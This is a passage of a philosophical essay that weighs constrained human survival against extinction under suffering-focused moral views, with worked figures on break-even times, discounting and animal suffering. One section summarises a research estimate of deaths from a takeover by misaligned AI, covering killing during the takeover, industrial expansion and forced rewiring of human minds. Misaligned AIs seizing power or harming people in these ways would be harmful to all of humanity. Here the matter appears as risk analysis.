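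The survey can also be applied directly to the standard example, in which 89% of the time is good. Every average in the table is below 89%, even the one for mild happiness set against extreme suffering. So the average participant would apparently think it better for such a world to exist, even though Caviola and colleagues found that people weigh suffering more heavily than happiness. Participants varied a lot, though, and some probably wanted more than 89%. They were also imagining a small world, and were not told how long it lasted or who ran it.

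*Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* draws a gloomier conclusion from the same research. It applies the asymmetry to the life evaluations in the World Happiness Report and gets a negative total for the world as it is now. But those evaluations run from 0 to 10 with no marked neutral point, so the result depends on which score one treats as neutral.

The choice between survival and extinction is almost entirely about people who would otherwise never exist, and another experiment comes closer to that choice. Caviola and colleagues asked 157 people to imagine a world of one million people whose lives were exactly neutral, and to rate the effect of adding one more person on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better). Adding an extremely happy person scored 5.06 on average and adding an extremely unhappy one scored 3.08, which are about equally far from the midpoint of 4. This surprised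 the researchers, who had expected suffering to count for more. It also conflicts with the procreation asymmetry, on which adding the happy person would make no difference. A seven-point scale is too coarse to show exactly how much more suffering counts than happiness, since people who think one change slightly worse and the other slightly better might pick matching numbers, but the results don't support a factor as high as 3.

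### Suffering that nothing can make up for

On a lexical threshold view, happiness can outweigh ordinary suffering, but no amount of happiness can outweigh suffering beyond a certain severity. "Lexical" refers to the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same.

It can seem natural to think that no amount of pleasure for others can make up for one person's intense pain. In a small pilot study that Caviola and colleagues describe, the psychologists Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman asked 14 people whether they would press a button that gave one person a minute of intense pain and ten others a minute of equally intense pleasure. All refused. When asked how many people would have to receive the pleasure before they would press it, all but one said that no number would be enough. But they may have refused because they didn't want to hurt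 someone, rather than because they judged the outcome bad.

Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, shows that one can derive the lexical threshold view from premises that have nothing to do with buttons or hurting anyone. The argument uses two kinds of bad life. A lousy life is almost but not quite worth living, and a tortured life is extremely bad from start to finish. The argument then has two main premises:

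- Some number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, is worse than any number of lousy lives.
- However many good lives are added to a world, adding enough bad lives along with them makes the world worse, even if the bad lives are only lousy.

It also needs to assume that the ranking of populations is complete, transitive and separable. Completeness means that any two populations are comparable. Transitivity means that if population A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Separability means that people whom a choice doesn't affect make no difference to which option is better.

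The argument below uses the figures from the concentrated variant of the standard example, in which 132 billion people have good lives and about 1.3 billion suffer unbearably from birth to death.

1. A single tortured life is worse than any number of lousy lives. Suppose it weren't, and one tortured life were at least as good as a million lousy ones. Then two tortured lives would be at least as good as two million lousy ones, and so on up to ten billion tortured lives, which would be at least as good as ten quadrillion lousy ones. That contradicts the first premise.
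2. By the second premise, some number of lousy lives would outweigh the 132 billion good lives. Say that it is a quadrillion. Adding both groups to the world would then be worse than adding nobody.
3. By step 1, one tortured life is worse than those quadrillion lousy lives. Replacing them with it makes the outcome worse still.
4. So adding 132 billion good lives and one tortured life is worse than adding nobody.

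The quadrillion and the 132 billion could each be any number, so no population of good lives, however large or happy, can make up for one tortured life.

On this view, one such life is enough to make a future worse than painless extinction. The concentrated variant contains about 1.3 billion of them, each totalling −1,500, so it is worse than extinction despite its total of +5.9 trillion. The spread variant contains exactly the same amount of suffering, but every life in it totals about +44, so there are no tortured lives and the threshold has no effect. This variant may be much better than an empty world.

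This difference arises because Mogensen sets the threshold by how well a whole life goes, while others set it by how bad an experience is. *Clarifying lexical thresholds* (Vinding, 2020) includes a definition based on how disagreeable a state of mind is. On that definition, the nine unbearable months in each life of the spread variant could cross the threshold, however good the rest of the life was. The choice between the two versions depends partly on whether people can make up for their own suffering with their own happiness. Many seem to think so, since they accept painful treatment to live longer. But in an informal survey of 99 people that Vinding cites, about 45% said they wouldn't endure even one minute of intense suffering for any number of extra happy years. On their view, the +44 would be wrong because it lets good years cancel unbearable months.

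#### Ways out of the argument

Mogensen doesn't endorse the conclusion and examines the drawbacks of rejecting each part of the argument. Mogensen can't take seriously the idea of giving up transitivity. Giving up separability would allow the value of having children to depend on how the ancient Egyptians fared, which the philosopher Derek Parfit thought absurd.

It is easier to give up completeness and say that some populations are neither better nor worse than each other, nor equally good. Step 1 then fails, and the argument shows only that some large number of tortured lives outweighs any number of good ones. If that number is ten billion, the concentrated variant stays below it and would take about 75,000 years to reach it. But Mogensen proves that, even without completeness, a future with a single tortured life is never at least as good as one without the added people. A defender of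 survival could therefore say at most that survival and extinction can't be ranked.

Anyone who rejects the first premise outright must accept that ten billion lives of unrelieved agony would be better than some vast number of lives that just miss being worth living. The total view accepts this, because enough slightly negative lives add up to a worse total than any fixed negative number. Many philosophers find this conclusion repugnant, though some don't see why. Those who accept it can keep the +5.9 trillion and prefer constrained survival to extinction.

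The second premise would be false if some lives were so good that no number of lousy lives could outweigh them. Mogensen explains how this could work by giving each life two scores. The first covers what is deep and important in life, such as autonomy or meaning, and the second covers more trivial goods and bads. The population with the higher total on the first score is better, and the second score only breaks ties. Lousy lives are neutral on the first score, so they can never outweigh lives that are deeply good. Nebel's *Totalism Without Repugnance* develops a theory of this general kind.

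A free humanity might use this way out, since autonomous and meaningful lives could add up to enough on the first score to outweigh some tortured ones, but people under lasting constraint might not be able to. If losing their say over their affairs left their lives pleasant but neutral in what is deep and important, 132 billion of them would add nothing to the first score, and the tortured caste would determine the result. Much depends on what counts as deep, and plausible candidates include friendship and raising children, both of which people can have without political power.

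#### Extinction and the sharp line

Mogensen thinks the greatest drawback of the lexical threshold view is that it seems to make extinction desirable, since any long future will almost certainly include someone whose life falls below the threshold. As with strict negative utilitarianism, freedom would then make no difference unless free people could prevent every such life. Free people might be more likely to manage this than people under a cap on technology, who could be forbidden forever from learning how to cure some diseases.

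A defender could also set the threshold so low that perhaps nobody will ever reach it. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"*, Vinding adds that the view compares terrible lives only with good ones, and not with other bad things, such as killing or violating rights, which might be just as serious. A violent extinction could therefore be worse than survival even for someone who accepts the whole argument, while a voluntary one, in which people stopped having children, might be better.

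Mogensen also tests the view against Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", in which a city's happiness depends on keeping one child in a filthy cellar. Mogensen thinks readers who side with those who leave are reacting to the wrong of using the child, rather than agreeing that no happiness can make up for such misery. If the child lived in a distant country and could be helped only by destroying the city, Mogensen no longer feels that the happiness fails to justify letting the suffering continue. Vinding replies that the child's suffering, though horrific, is far from the worst possible, and that destroying a city causes harms of its own. A fairer test would ask whether to create the city and the child together where nothing existed before. That is also closer to the question about people born under constraint, nearly all of whom do not exist yet.

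Lexical threshold views also face a problem near the threshold. Gustafsson imagines one future in which everyone enjoys a century of bliss and then one person feels, for an instant, the mildest pain that counts as severe. In the other, everyone spends a century in pain that falls just short of severe. Lexical threshold views seem to imply that the second future is better, which is hard to believe. Vinding answers that classical utilitarianism has a sharp line too, because the faintest pain is worse than any number of neutral moments. This comparison isn't very convincing, since a faint pain is only slightly bad, while a pain just over the lexical threshold is worse than any amount of pain just under it. Vinding's better answer is that extreme suffering can be worse than any amount of mild discomfort without there being a precise point between them where this begins. The view can then still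 apply clearly to a life of −1,500, though not to borderline suffering.

Lexical threshold views count happiness as good, but hold that it can't outweigh the worst suffering. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* points out that someone can think more happiness is good and still deny that it outweighs very bad lives. On such a view, the happiness of the 132 billion would be a reason to prefer their constrained future to a less happy one with the same number of tortured lives, but it wouldn't make either future better than extinction.

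### Unmet wants and cravings

People who have lived under constraint for generations may not want what they are denied. On views that judge a life by whether the person's wants are met, it is hard to say whether the constraint leaves them worse off.

*A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (Fehige, 1998) defends antifrustrationism, the view that having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having the preference at all. Only frustrated preferences affect how good a world is. *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires* (Dietz, 2023) reports one of Fehige's examples, in which someone paints the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and gives Kate a pill that makes her wish for that tree to be red. Kate now has an extra satisfied wish, but it is hard to believe that anyone has done her a favour.

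If satisfied preferences add no value, the good years in the standard example are better only because they contain fewer frustrations. Antifrustrationism therefore compares the unmet wants in each future. Painless extinction frustrates the wishes of a billion people to go on living, see their children grow up and finish what they have started. Constrained survival avoids this, but over 10,000 years it produces about 133 billion people, each with some unmet wants. Extinction would be worse only if it frustrated each person more than about 133 times as much as a whole life under constraint did. That is possible if the survivors want little and get nearly all of it, but it seems unlikely when they include people in unbearable pain who want it to stop.

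Under antifrustrationism, whether it is wrong to deny political power to people who don't want it depends on why they don't want it. A child born in the hundredth generation may never form the wish to vote. Denying that child the vote would then leave no preference unmet, so it wouldn't be wrong on this view. But the first generation does want a say, and if their rulers used drugs or propaganda to remove that wish, they would be acting against what those people wanted at the time, including any wish not to be manipulated. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* describes a pill that makes a happy person abandon their career, goals and loved ones but raises their lifetime wellbeing. On views that count newly satisfied desires as a benefit, the new satisfactions could justify the pill. Under antifrustrationism, they have no positive value, so they couldn't make up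 for a wish that the pill had overridden.

Dietz finds it difficult to separate satisfying the wants people already have from giving them new ones. If someone hypnotises a woman into wanting a copy of *The Song of Roland*, it seems that getting the book is good for her, even if the hypnosis was not. By the same reasoning, once rulers have made people love spectacle, providing it is good for those people. Dietz also mentions theories that count the desires a person would have under idealised conditions, such as having better information. On such a theory, the child of the hundredth generation could have frustrated desires after all, if she would want self-government once she understood it. But it is hard to know what she would want, because the experience that informed her might also change her.

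*Tranquilism* (Gloor, 2017) evaluates experiences from the inside and ignores preferences a person isn't feeling at the time. On this view, a moment is as good as it can be for someone if they have no cravings. A craving is a conscious need for something about the present experience to be different, such as an urge to smoke or to be rid of a headache. Stronger cravings are worse. Pleasure is useful because it drives out cravings, but being absorbed in a task or meditating calmly does that equally well. Dreamless sleep is also free of cravings, because the sleeper experiences nothing.

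Gloor imagines someone lying in bed at three in the morning, warm and half asleep, who learns that the most intense pleasure of their life is a short, cold walk away, though they would remember none of it afterwards. They might get up if they have set themselves the goal of experiencing great pleasure. But if they feel no need to go, Gloor thinks it is perfectly fine to stay, because nothing about the present moment is a problem for them.

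The standard example is worse under tranquilism than its table suggests. A year can be good on balance and still contain a great deal of thirst, boredom, worry and discomfort. Tranquilists would therefore find something bad in the 89% of good time as well as in the rest, and nothing bad in an empty world. A free future would also be worse than painless extinction under tranquilism, as it is under strict negative utilitarianism, because people in it would still have cravings.

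Tranquilism and antifrustrationism disagree about a person who would like a say in government but hardly ever thinks about it. Antifrustrationists count her unmet preference as bad whether or not she is thinking about it, while tranquilists count it only when she feels the lack. Tranquilism implies that if her rulers kept her busy and entertained, or gave her a drug that reliably prevented longing, each of her moments could be as good as any free person's. This seems to get something wrong about her situation, though it is less obviously wrong for someone who is content without drugs or deception. Gloor defends contentment against John Stuart Mill's claim that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied, on the grounds that the fool does not feel that anything is missing from his life.

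Gloor leaves room for an objection on the woman's behalf, because tranquilism covers only the value of experiences. People also have goals they have thought about and care about achieving, and a complete moral view could count those too. So the tranquilist judgement in favour of an empty world needn't settle whether extinction would be better overall, since extinction would stop people alive now from achieving their goals. But those goals give no reason to create later generations for their own sake, and on tranquilism a happy new life is never valuable in itself.

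Gloor considers the objection that happiness may contain its own evaluation, a wish for the experience to continue, just as suffering contains a wish for it to end. Gloor replies that some happiness contains no such wish. For example, people who feel blissfully content after taking a sleeping pill seldom fight to stay awake. This example shows that happiness doesn't always involve wanting more of it, but it doesn't show that such happiness is worth no more than being unconscious. Gloor accepts that people can agree about what these states are like and still disagree about whether happiness is valuable in itself.

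### Thwarted autonomy as a harm

On the views above, constraint is bad only because of the pain, frustration or craving it causes, unless one also accepts the idea of deeper goods. *Exit Duty Generator* (Häyry, 2023) treats constraint as a harm in its own right. Like strict negative utilitarianism, Häyry's theory counts only bad things, but it counts two kinds, each the thwarting of a need. All beings that can feel have a need not to suffer, and autonomous agents also have a need to live according to their own will or reason. In this theory, thwarting the second need is as bad as thwarting the first, even when it causes no pain.

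Constraint therefore adds a harm to every year, including the good ones. If living without a say counted as an arbitrary −1 per year, the standard example would fall from −0.30 to −1.30 per person-year. Häyry wouldn't accept such a sum, because Häyry thinks measuring and comparing amounts of harm is probably impracticable when only suffering counts, and plainly unfeasible when autonomy counts as well.

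Häyry excludes some unmet wants, such as the wish for a new smartphone every other year, which advertisers create and people could do without. A say over collective affairs seems much more likely to count, since groups as well as individuals can have a will that others override. The theory can also explain what might be wrong with the drugged and contented subject's situation. If her rulers have stunted her ability to direct her own life, they have thwarted a fundamental need, whether or not she notices.

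Häyry decides in steps whether a harm creates a duty. If something thwarts a group's fundamental needs but its members accept it, nobody has a duty to intervene. If they don't accept it and can end it themselves, doing so would be prudent but not a moral duty. If they can't end it, others have a provisional duty to help them. If helping would thwart someone else's fundamental needs, Häyry defers the case to a wider ethical inquiry, which may draw on any reasonable moral view.

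People under lasting constraint can't lift it themselves, and Häyry advises assuming that people haven't accepted what thwarts their needs unless there is evidence that they have. So somebody has a provisional duty to free them, most obviously their rulers. If freeing them would thwart the rulers' own autonomy, the case goes to the wider inquiry. The case is harder when people sincerely accept the arrangement. Nobody has a duty to change anything if that acceptance is autonomous. Acceptance that their rulers engineered probably shouldn't count, but Häyry gives no test for telling the two apart after many generations.

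Häyry's theory treats extinction differently depending on who chooses it. Häyry thinks humans would be wise to end their species if they all freely agreed to, because the longer people exist, the more pain and thwarted autonomy there will be. But they would have no duty to do it, and nobody may impose extinction on them. Häyry imagines a Big Red Button that would make humankind vanish instantly. A theory that counts only suffering might require anyone who could press the button to do so. Under Häyry's theory, people who want to go on living have accepted the harm that comes with living, and those who disagree may end their own lives but not anyone else's.

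In the concentrated variant, then, the remedy has to help the 1% who suffer from birth to death. Others would have a provisional duty to relieve their suffering, or to help them die if they wanted to and couldn't do it alone. Their suffering wouldn't permit anyone to kill the other 99%. People would also have a strong provisional duty not to have more children, since children can't consent in advance to the pain and lost autonomy. This duty conflicts with the autonomy of people who want to be parents, so the wider inquiry has to consider it too.

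Häyry responds only briefly to the charge of ignoring happiness, saying that it seems callous to let some people's happiness count against others' suffering, and that removing what makes people miserable often makes it possible for them to be happy anyway. The first point has some force in the concentrated variant, where one group would enjoy the good years while another suffered. It has much less in the spread variant, where the same people suffer for nine months and enjoy the 67 good years.

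Counting autonomy is also not enough to rule out causing extinction. Killing a billion people against their will would thwart the autonomy of a billion people once, while constrained survival would thwart that of about 133 billion throughout their lives. Anyone who added up these harms could conclude that pressing the button was the lesser violation. Häyry avoids this conclusion by refusing to add up such harms and by letting people accept the burdens of their own existence. He acknowledges that deferring conflicts takes the theory outside standard utilitarianism. One can therefore believe, as Häyry does, that a constrained future contains more harm than an empty one and that its inhabitants are still entitled to it.

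## How long survival lasts and how extinction happens

An extinction score of 0 leaves out what people suffer as they die. If eight billion people died badly enough, extinction could contain more suffering than a short period of constrained survival. The result therefore depends partly on how quick the extinction is and how long survival lasts. A quick extinction limits how much people can suffer while dying, and over a prolonged survival even a modest yearly amount of suffering adds up to a very large total.

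### The dying and the absence afterwards

Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, distinguishes going extinct, the process in which people die, from being extinct, the state that follows. Two people might agree that it would be bad if a pandemic killed everyone. One might object only to the horrific suffering and the roughly eight billion lives cut short. The other might also object that it would prevent a vast number of future people from existing, and consider this by far the worst part.

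Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second destroys all future value. His reasoning assumes that the survivors' future would be worth having. If their descendants lived as in the standard example, the second war would destroy 5.9 trillion units of net value on the total view, but on strict negative utilitarianism it would prevent 3 trillion units of suffering.

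Torres groups views on extinction into three positions. On equivalence views, extinction is only as bad as the dying, so it doesn't matter in itself that nobody comes afterwards. On further-loss views, the absence of people is also bad because happiness, art, science or shared projects are lost. On pro-extinctionist views, the absence of people is better than continued human existence, though most people who hold them also believe that a violent extinction would be terrible and wrong to cause.

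These positions compare extinction with human existence in general, so they don't always settle whether extinction is better or worse than constrained survival. On a weighted view, for example, extinction can be worse than a free future but better than a constrained one. Equivalence theorists must also ask whether the presence of miserable people is bad, even if the absence of happy people isn't. If it is, longer survival could be worse than shorter survival.

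### The break-even time

Under strict negative utilitarianism, constrained survival is better than a painful extinction at first and becomes worse later. The break-even time is

T = D / S,

where D is the total suffering involved in the extinction and S is the suffering in one year of constrained survival.

In the standard example, S is 300 million, and an unbearable day counts as about 0.055 units, 1/365 of an unbearable year. If eight billion people each suffer one unbearable day as they die, D is about 438 million and T is about a year and a half. If each suffers an unbearable year, D is 160 billion and T is about 530 years.

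Both times are short compared with 10,000 years. For extinction to contain as much suffering as the full period of constrained survival, each of the eight billion would have to suffer unbearably for nearly nineteen years, and such an extinction would not be quick. Fear would add some suffering. Torres argues that people who knew that humanity was ending would suffer in ways that other disasters don't cause, since they couldn't console themselves that life would go on for others. But even if everyone spent a bad year, at −1, dreading the end, the break-even time would rise by only about 27 years.

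A gentle extinction could be much worse than a violent one on this measure. Bostrom (2026) estimates in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people now alive have about 40 years left on average. If they all stopped having children and lived out those years with 0.30 units of suffering each per year, their suffering would total 96 billion units. That is as much as in 320 years of constrained survival and over 200 times as much as in the extinction that takes one unbearable day. Strict negative utilitarianism therefore implies that eight billion agonising deaths are better than eight billion mostly pleasant remaining lives. Anyone who finds that ranking unbelievable also has reason to distrust the break-even times, because both come from counting only suffering.

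Weighted views have a break-even time only if a constrained year scores below zero. It does when suffering is weighted by a factor of 5. That factor also applies to the suffering of dying, so survival takes about three and a half years to become as bad as the extinction with one unbearable day. With a factor of 2, survival is better from the start.

### When survival begins with mass death

The standard example has one billion people living under constraint, but eight billion are alive today. The break-even times above count eight billion deaths against extinction but leave out what happened to the other seven billion people in the constrained survival case. They might have died when the constraint was imposed.

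Some researchers expect a loss of control to AI to go this way. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had just joined OpenAI's board, expects humans to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it without more robust alignment, and warned that "most people could die" as a result.

Ryan Greenblatt gives numbers in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published in 2025. Supposing that misaligned AIs, which act against their developers' intentions, seize effectively all power, Greenblatt guesses that about half of the people then alive would die on average, and that the chance of human extinction is about 25%. The estimate considers three causes of death:

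- **Industrial expansion.** AIs that cared nothing for humans would probably kill them as a by-product of building, for instance by boiling the oceans. Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction from this at 15%, and the chance that a large share of people die, including the cases of extinction, at 25%.
- **The takeover itself.** Killing people could help AIs to seize power or keep it, and failed attempts could kill many too. If industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, Greenblatt expects the takeover to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone.
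- **A wish to kill or alter people.** Training might leave AIs with strange preferences about humans. Greenblatt thinks this unlikely, and gives it a 4% chance of causing extinction and an 8% chance of causing many deaths.

The first figure is fairly low because, as Nesov says, keeping humans alive would require very little of the AIs. Greenblatt thinks it would probably delay their expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. The AIs might care slightly about humans, or others who care, such as aliens, might offer the AIs something in return for human survival. Greenblatt puts the chance of at least a small motive at about 85%, and the chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough at about 20%, because the AIs might be impatient, race one another, or never get round to acting on so minor a concern.

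These are rough guesses, and the result is sensitive to them. One reader of the notes gave no more than a 10–15% chance that AIs would care even a little, which would make extinction the most likely outcome. Greenblatt also defines the terms unusually. Extinction can take up to 300 years after the takeover, and death includes drastic changes to a person's mind without informed consent, such as rewiring everyone to approve of the AI. The estimates would therefore count a world full of such people as extinct, though many would call it a form of constrained survival.

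In the 75% of cases without extinction, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die on average, or 2.8 billion out of eight billion. That average could combine cases in which almost everyone lives with cases in which almost nobody does. Either way, constrained survival after an AI takeover could easily begin with deaths on an unprecedented scale.

Deaths that happen in the same way in both futures don't affect which is worse. If seven billion people die under constrained survival just as they would under extinction, only the remaining billion deaths count against extinction. If each of those people suffers for one unbearable day, the total is about 55 million units. Constrained survival produces that much in 67 days, so the break-even time falls from a year and a half to 67 days. If each suffers for an unbearable year, it falls from about 530 years to 67 years.

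The break-even time is ten weeks however many people survive, even 5.2 billion, as long as they live in the same conditions, because an unbearable day contains as much suffering as 67 average days under constraint. The longer figure of a year and a half comes from assuming that seven billion people are absent from the constrained future without having suffered.

Even ten weeks may overstate how long survival can last before early extinction is better under strict negative utilitarianism. If the constrained population eventually dies out in the same painful way, survival only postpones the last billion's deaths. Both futures then contain that suffering, and early extinction is better on this view from the first day.

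### When length makes no difference

On some views, ten thousand years of constrained survival is no better or worse than ten. If a future's value is the average welfare of the people in it, the standard example scores +0.59 per person-year however long it lasts. If the average instead covers everyone who has ever lived, it shifts as more people are born, but always in the same direction if conditions stay the same. Longer survival can then have a larger effect, but it can't turn a good effect into a bad one.

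Lexical threshold views also make the length of survival irrelevant in one respect, since no number of additional good years can make up for suffering beyond the threshold. If the threshold applies to whole lives, the concentrated variant crosses it almost at once, because about 133,000 people a year, or one every four minutes, are born into lives of unbroken agony. Even a painful extinction might not cross it, because a person who has lived well and then dies in agony over a single day hasn't had a tortured life.

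If the threshold applies to experiences, a painful extinction also crosses it, and how long survival lasts matters again. Eight billion unbearable days add up to about 22 million person-years beyond the threshold. Constrained survival adds 10 million every year, so it becomes worse after a little over two years. Unless extinction is painless, someone who holds this version can't say that only constrained survival contains unbearable suffering.

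The length of survival also makes no difference under some moral rules. Knutsson and Vinding describe the philosopher Ohlsson's view that it is unacceptable to benefit people with acceptable lives if doing so requires someone else's death, unbearable suffering or degradation. On this view, the good years of the 99% in the concentrated variant could not justify the agony of the 1%, whether the arrangement lasted one year or ten thousand. But this rule is about which trade-offs people may make, and it doesn't rank the two futures.

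### What people now alive would lose

Even an instant and painless extinction would harm the people it killed by depriving them of the good life they would otherwise have had. The size of the harm depends on what that life would have been like. This view is more common than the Epicurean one, which holds that death harms no one because a dead person no longer exists to be harmed. In the standard example, forty more years of life are worth about 24 units on average. For someone who would spend them in unrelieved agony, they are worth −800, so death would be no loss.

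If only people now alive count, as on the person-affecting approach that Bostrom adopts, constrained survival is better than extinction by about 24 units for each survivor, and nothing that happens after the last of them dies, roughly a century from now, matters. If miserable future lives also count, but happy ones do not, the answer depends on the variant. In the spread variant, every later life is above the zero level, so survival remains better however long it lasts. In the concentrated variant, the tortured lives that begin each year total −200 million units. After about 118 years, these lives together outweigh what a billion present people would gain from survival.

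Suffering-focused views that evaluate only experiences give no weight to the loss of future years, but other suffering-focused views can. In *Minimalist versions of objective list theories of wellbeing*, Vinding considers theories that list several things as bad for people and nothing as positively good. The list can include premature death, both because it stops people from completing their projects and because it is bad in itself. These theories may treat death as a greater harm than more optimistic theories do.

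Suppose that each year of life lost counts as −1. If only the last billion people's deaths differ between the futures, this adds 40 billion units of harm to extinction, and the break-even time rises from ten weeks to about 133 years, still far short of 10,000 years. Each of those deaths would have to count for 3,000 units, as much as 150 unbearable years, to make extinction as bad as the whole of constrained survival. Even that figure leaves out premature deaths among the people born under constraint, which would have to count too.

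### Discounting later suffering

Since most of the suffering in constrained survival lies far in the future, someone could try to defend survival by giving later suffering less weight. Economists commonly discount future consumption at the rate

r = δ + ηg.

Here δ is pure time preference, a lower weight on welfare because it comes later. The second term is included because extra consumption matters less to richer people. In that term, g is the economic growth rate and η measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls. Under a lasting cap on technology, growth would probably be close to zero, leaving only δ.

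Discounting at a constant yearly rate δ makes an endless stream of equal yearly suffering count as much as 1/δ years of it without discounting. At 1%, that is 100 years. Strict negative utilitarianism then prefers survival only if 1/δ is less than the break-even time T, so the discount rate must be greater than 1/T.

| People whose deaths differ | Unbearable time for each | Break-even time | Discount rate needed |
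|---|---|---|---|
| Eight billion | One day | 1.5 years | 68% |
| Eight billion | One year | 533 years | 0.19% |
| One billion | One day | 67 days | 548% |
| One billion | One year | 67 years | 1.5% |

In *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, Nesje, Drupp and colleagues asked experts about discounting over at least a century. The median value of δ was 0% among philosophers and 0.5% among economists, and the means were 0.9% and 1.1%. The philosophers' figures are less reliable because only 15 of the 29 philosophers gave any numbers, compared with 185 economists.

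At the economists' median discount rate, survival would involve less discounted suffering than extinction if eight billion people each suffered an unbearable year only in the extinction future. If seven billion of them died that way in both futures, neither the median nor the two means would be high enough, but 3% would, which Bostrom calls a medium rate for discounting years in the lives of people now alive. If the dying took one day, none of these rates would be nearly high enough. If extinction were painless, no rate would be high enough, because any suffering under survival, however heavily discounted, is more than none.

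Even where discounting works, it is open to the objection that it counts the same suffering for less the later it happens. At 0.5% a year, torturing one person today counts as just as bad as torturing almost 150 people in a thousand years. The mathematician Frank Ramsey, who laid the foundations for this approach to saving, called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible".

Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, offer a more careful defence of discounting. They think it absurd that present welfare is better in itself than future welfare, but argue that people can have reasons to care more about the present. Later generations will probably be richer, and people have stronger ties to those close to them in time. Present people can also get help only from one another, while future people can get it from both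 present people and their own contemporaries. They compare this to miners trapped in two shafts joined by a tunnel that rescuers can pass through only from the first shaft to the second. Rescuers in the first shaft should give priority to the miners there, since nobody from the second can reach them.

Lasting constraint weakens two of these reasons. Later generations won't be richer if their technology never improves, and they can't do much to help one another if those in power prevent it. In the mine example, this is like knowing that nobody in the second shaft could dig. Beard and Kaczmarek acknowledge a similar problem, in which future people could help but predictably won't, and leave it for later work.

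Uncertainty about how long survival will last is a better reason to give later years less weight. The economist Nicholas Stern used a yearly extinction risk of 0.1%, which Beard and Kaczmarek describe as the least controversial part of the discount rate. At that risk, constrained survival would last about a thousand years on average, longer than any break-even time in the table. A chance of recovery would also shorten the expected period of constraint. But if survival is as secure as the standard example assumes, there is no extinction risk to include.

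Most of Beard and Kaczmarek's reasons concern how much present people should sacrifice for future people. These reasons could excuse someone from making great efforts to prevent suffering in the year 9000, but they don't make that suffering any less bad for the people who endure it. They therefore don't support ranking constrained survival above extinction.

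## Animals, artificial minds and the settlement of space

The totals so far include only human suffering, but on most suffering-focused views the suffering of any being matters. For each person alive there are about three animals on factory farms and more than a hundred million insects. Digital minds, which run on computers, could one day outnumber them all, and might also be able to suffer. Human welfare may therefore be a small part of the moral difference between constrained survival and extinction.

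### Farmed animals

People slaughter about 88 billion land animals a year for food, 78.5 billion of them chickens, according to the animal welfare organisation Four Paws (2026). They also kill at least 211 million farmed fish a day, or about 77 billion a year, by the lower of the estimates that Sentient Media reports. Most chickens live only a few weeks, so fewer land animals are alive at any one time than are slaughtered in a year. Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory farmed* estimates that around 23 billion land animals are on factory farms, about three-quarters of all land livestock, though the figure is uncertain. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, projects that the number of farmed animals alive at any time could double between 2023 and 2033, mostly because of shrimp and insects.

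If the one billion people in the standard example farmed at today's rate per person, they would keep about 2.9 billion land animals on factory farms at any time, or 29 trillion animal-years over 10,000 years. If we assume, only for illustration, that a year on such a farm is a tenth as bad as a bad human year, the farms would add 2.9 trillion units of suffering, almost as much as the 3 trillion that the people endure. With a weight of a fifth, they would add 5.8 trillion and cancel nearly all of the standard example's score of +5.9 trillion on the total view.

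Factory farms depend on modern drugs and feed, so a cap on technology at the level of 1800 would rule them out. A cap at the 2026 level would allow them, and might also block the most likely way of ending them. Sotala and Gloor report Ben West's argument that people who buy factory-farmed meat are lazy rather than evil, and would switch if meat grown from cells became cheaper. If rulers froze food technology before that happened, the farms could last as long as the cap did.

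Human extinction would end farming, but it would leave billions of animals in closed sheds with nobody to feed them or keep the ventilation running. Most would probably die within days or weeks.

### Wild animals

Humans also change how many wild animals exist, mainly by replacing forests and grassland with fields and towns. In *Humanity's Net Impact on Wild-Animal Suffering*, Brian Tomasik (2016), an essayist who writes on how to reduce suffering, tries to estimate the effect on insects. He cites an index in which invertebrate populations fell by 45% over forty years, but distrusts it. Such indices average across species, so they can exaggerate the fall in the number of animals. If 5,000 lions, 500 tigers and 50 bears become 4,500, 100 and 5, the three populations have fallen by an average of 60%, but the total number of animals has fallen by only 17%. Some well-known insect surveys also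 rely on traps that catch flying insects and miss those in the soil.

Tomasik therefore assumes a fall of only 10%. With about 10¹⁸ insects alive, that prevents 10¹⁷ insect-years every year, or about 14 million for each of the seven billion people in his calculation.

Whether this outweighs the harm of farming depends on how much each animal counts. Among mammals and birds alone, Tomasik finds a rough tie, since people prevent perhaps 50 billion wild ones from existing but keep 24 billion on farms, where life may be twice as bad. If animals count in proportion to their neurons, the suffering of farmed birds and mammals equals that of about 3 × 10¹⁵ wild insects, far fewer than the 10¹⁷ that people prevent from existing. If animals count in proportion to their body mass, cattle alone are equivalent to 7 × 10¹⁶ insects, and the result is close again.

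At Tomasik's figure per person, the one billion people in the standard example would prevent about 1.4 × 10²⁰ insect-years over 10,000 years. If an insect's year contains a millionth as much suffering as a bad human year, which is roughly the ratio of neurons in the two brains, human presence would prevent 140 trillion units of suffering. That is over twenty times the 6 trillion or so that the people and their farmed land animals endure. On these numbers, strict negative utilitarians should prefer constrained survival to extinction because it would prevent so many insects from existing. They would prefer extinction only if an insect's year contained less than about one twenty-four-millionth as much suffering as a bad human year.

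This result comes from multiplying an enormous number of insects by a guess about how much each one suffers. Insects may feel nothing, and a billion people with restricted technology might use land quite differently from people today. But anyone who adds up suffering across species has to choose a weight for insects, and even a tiny one can decide the comparison. Lexical threshold views are less affected by this problem, because they can hold that no insect suffers severely enough to cross the threshold.

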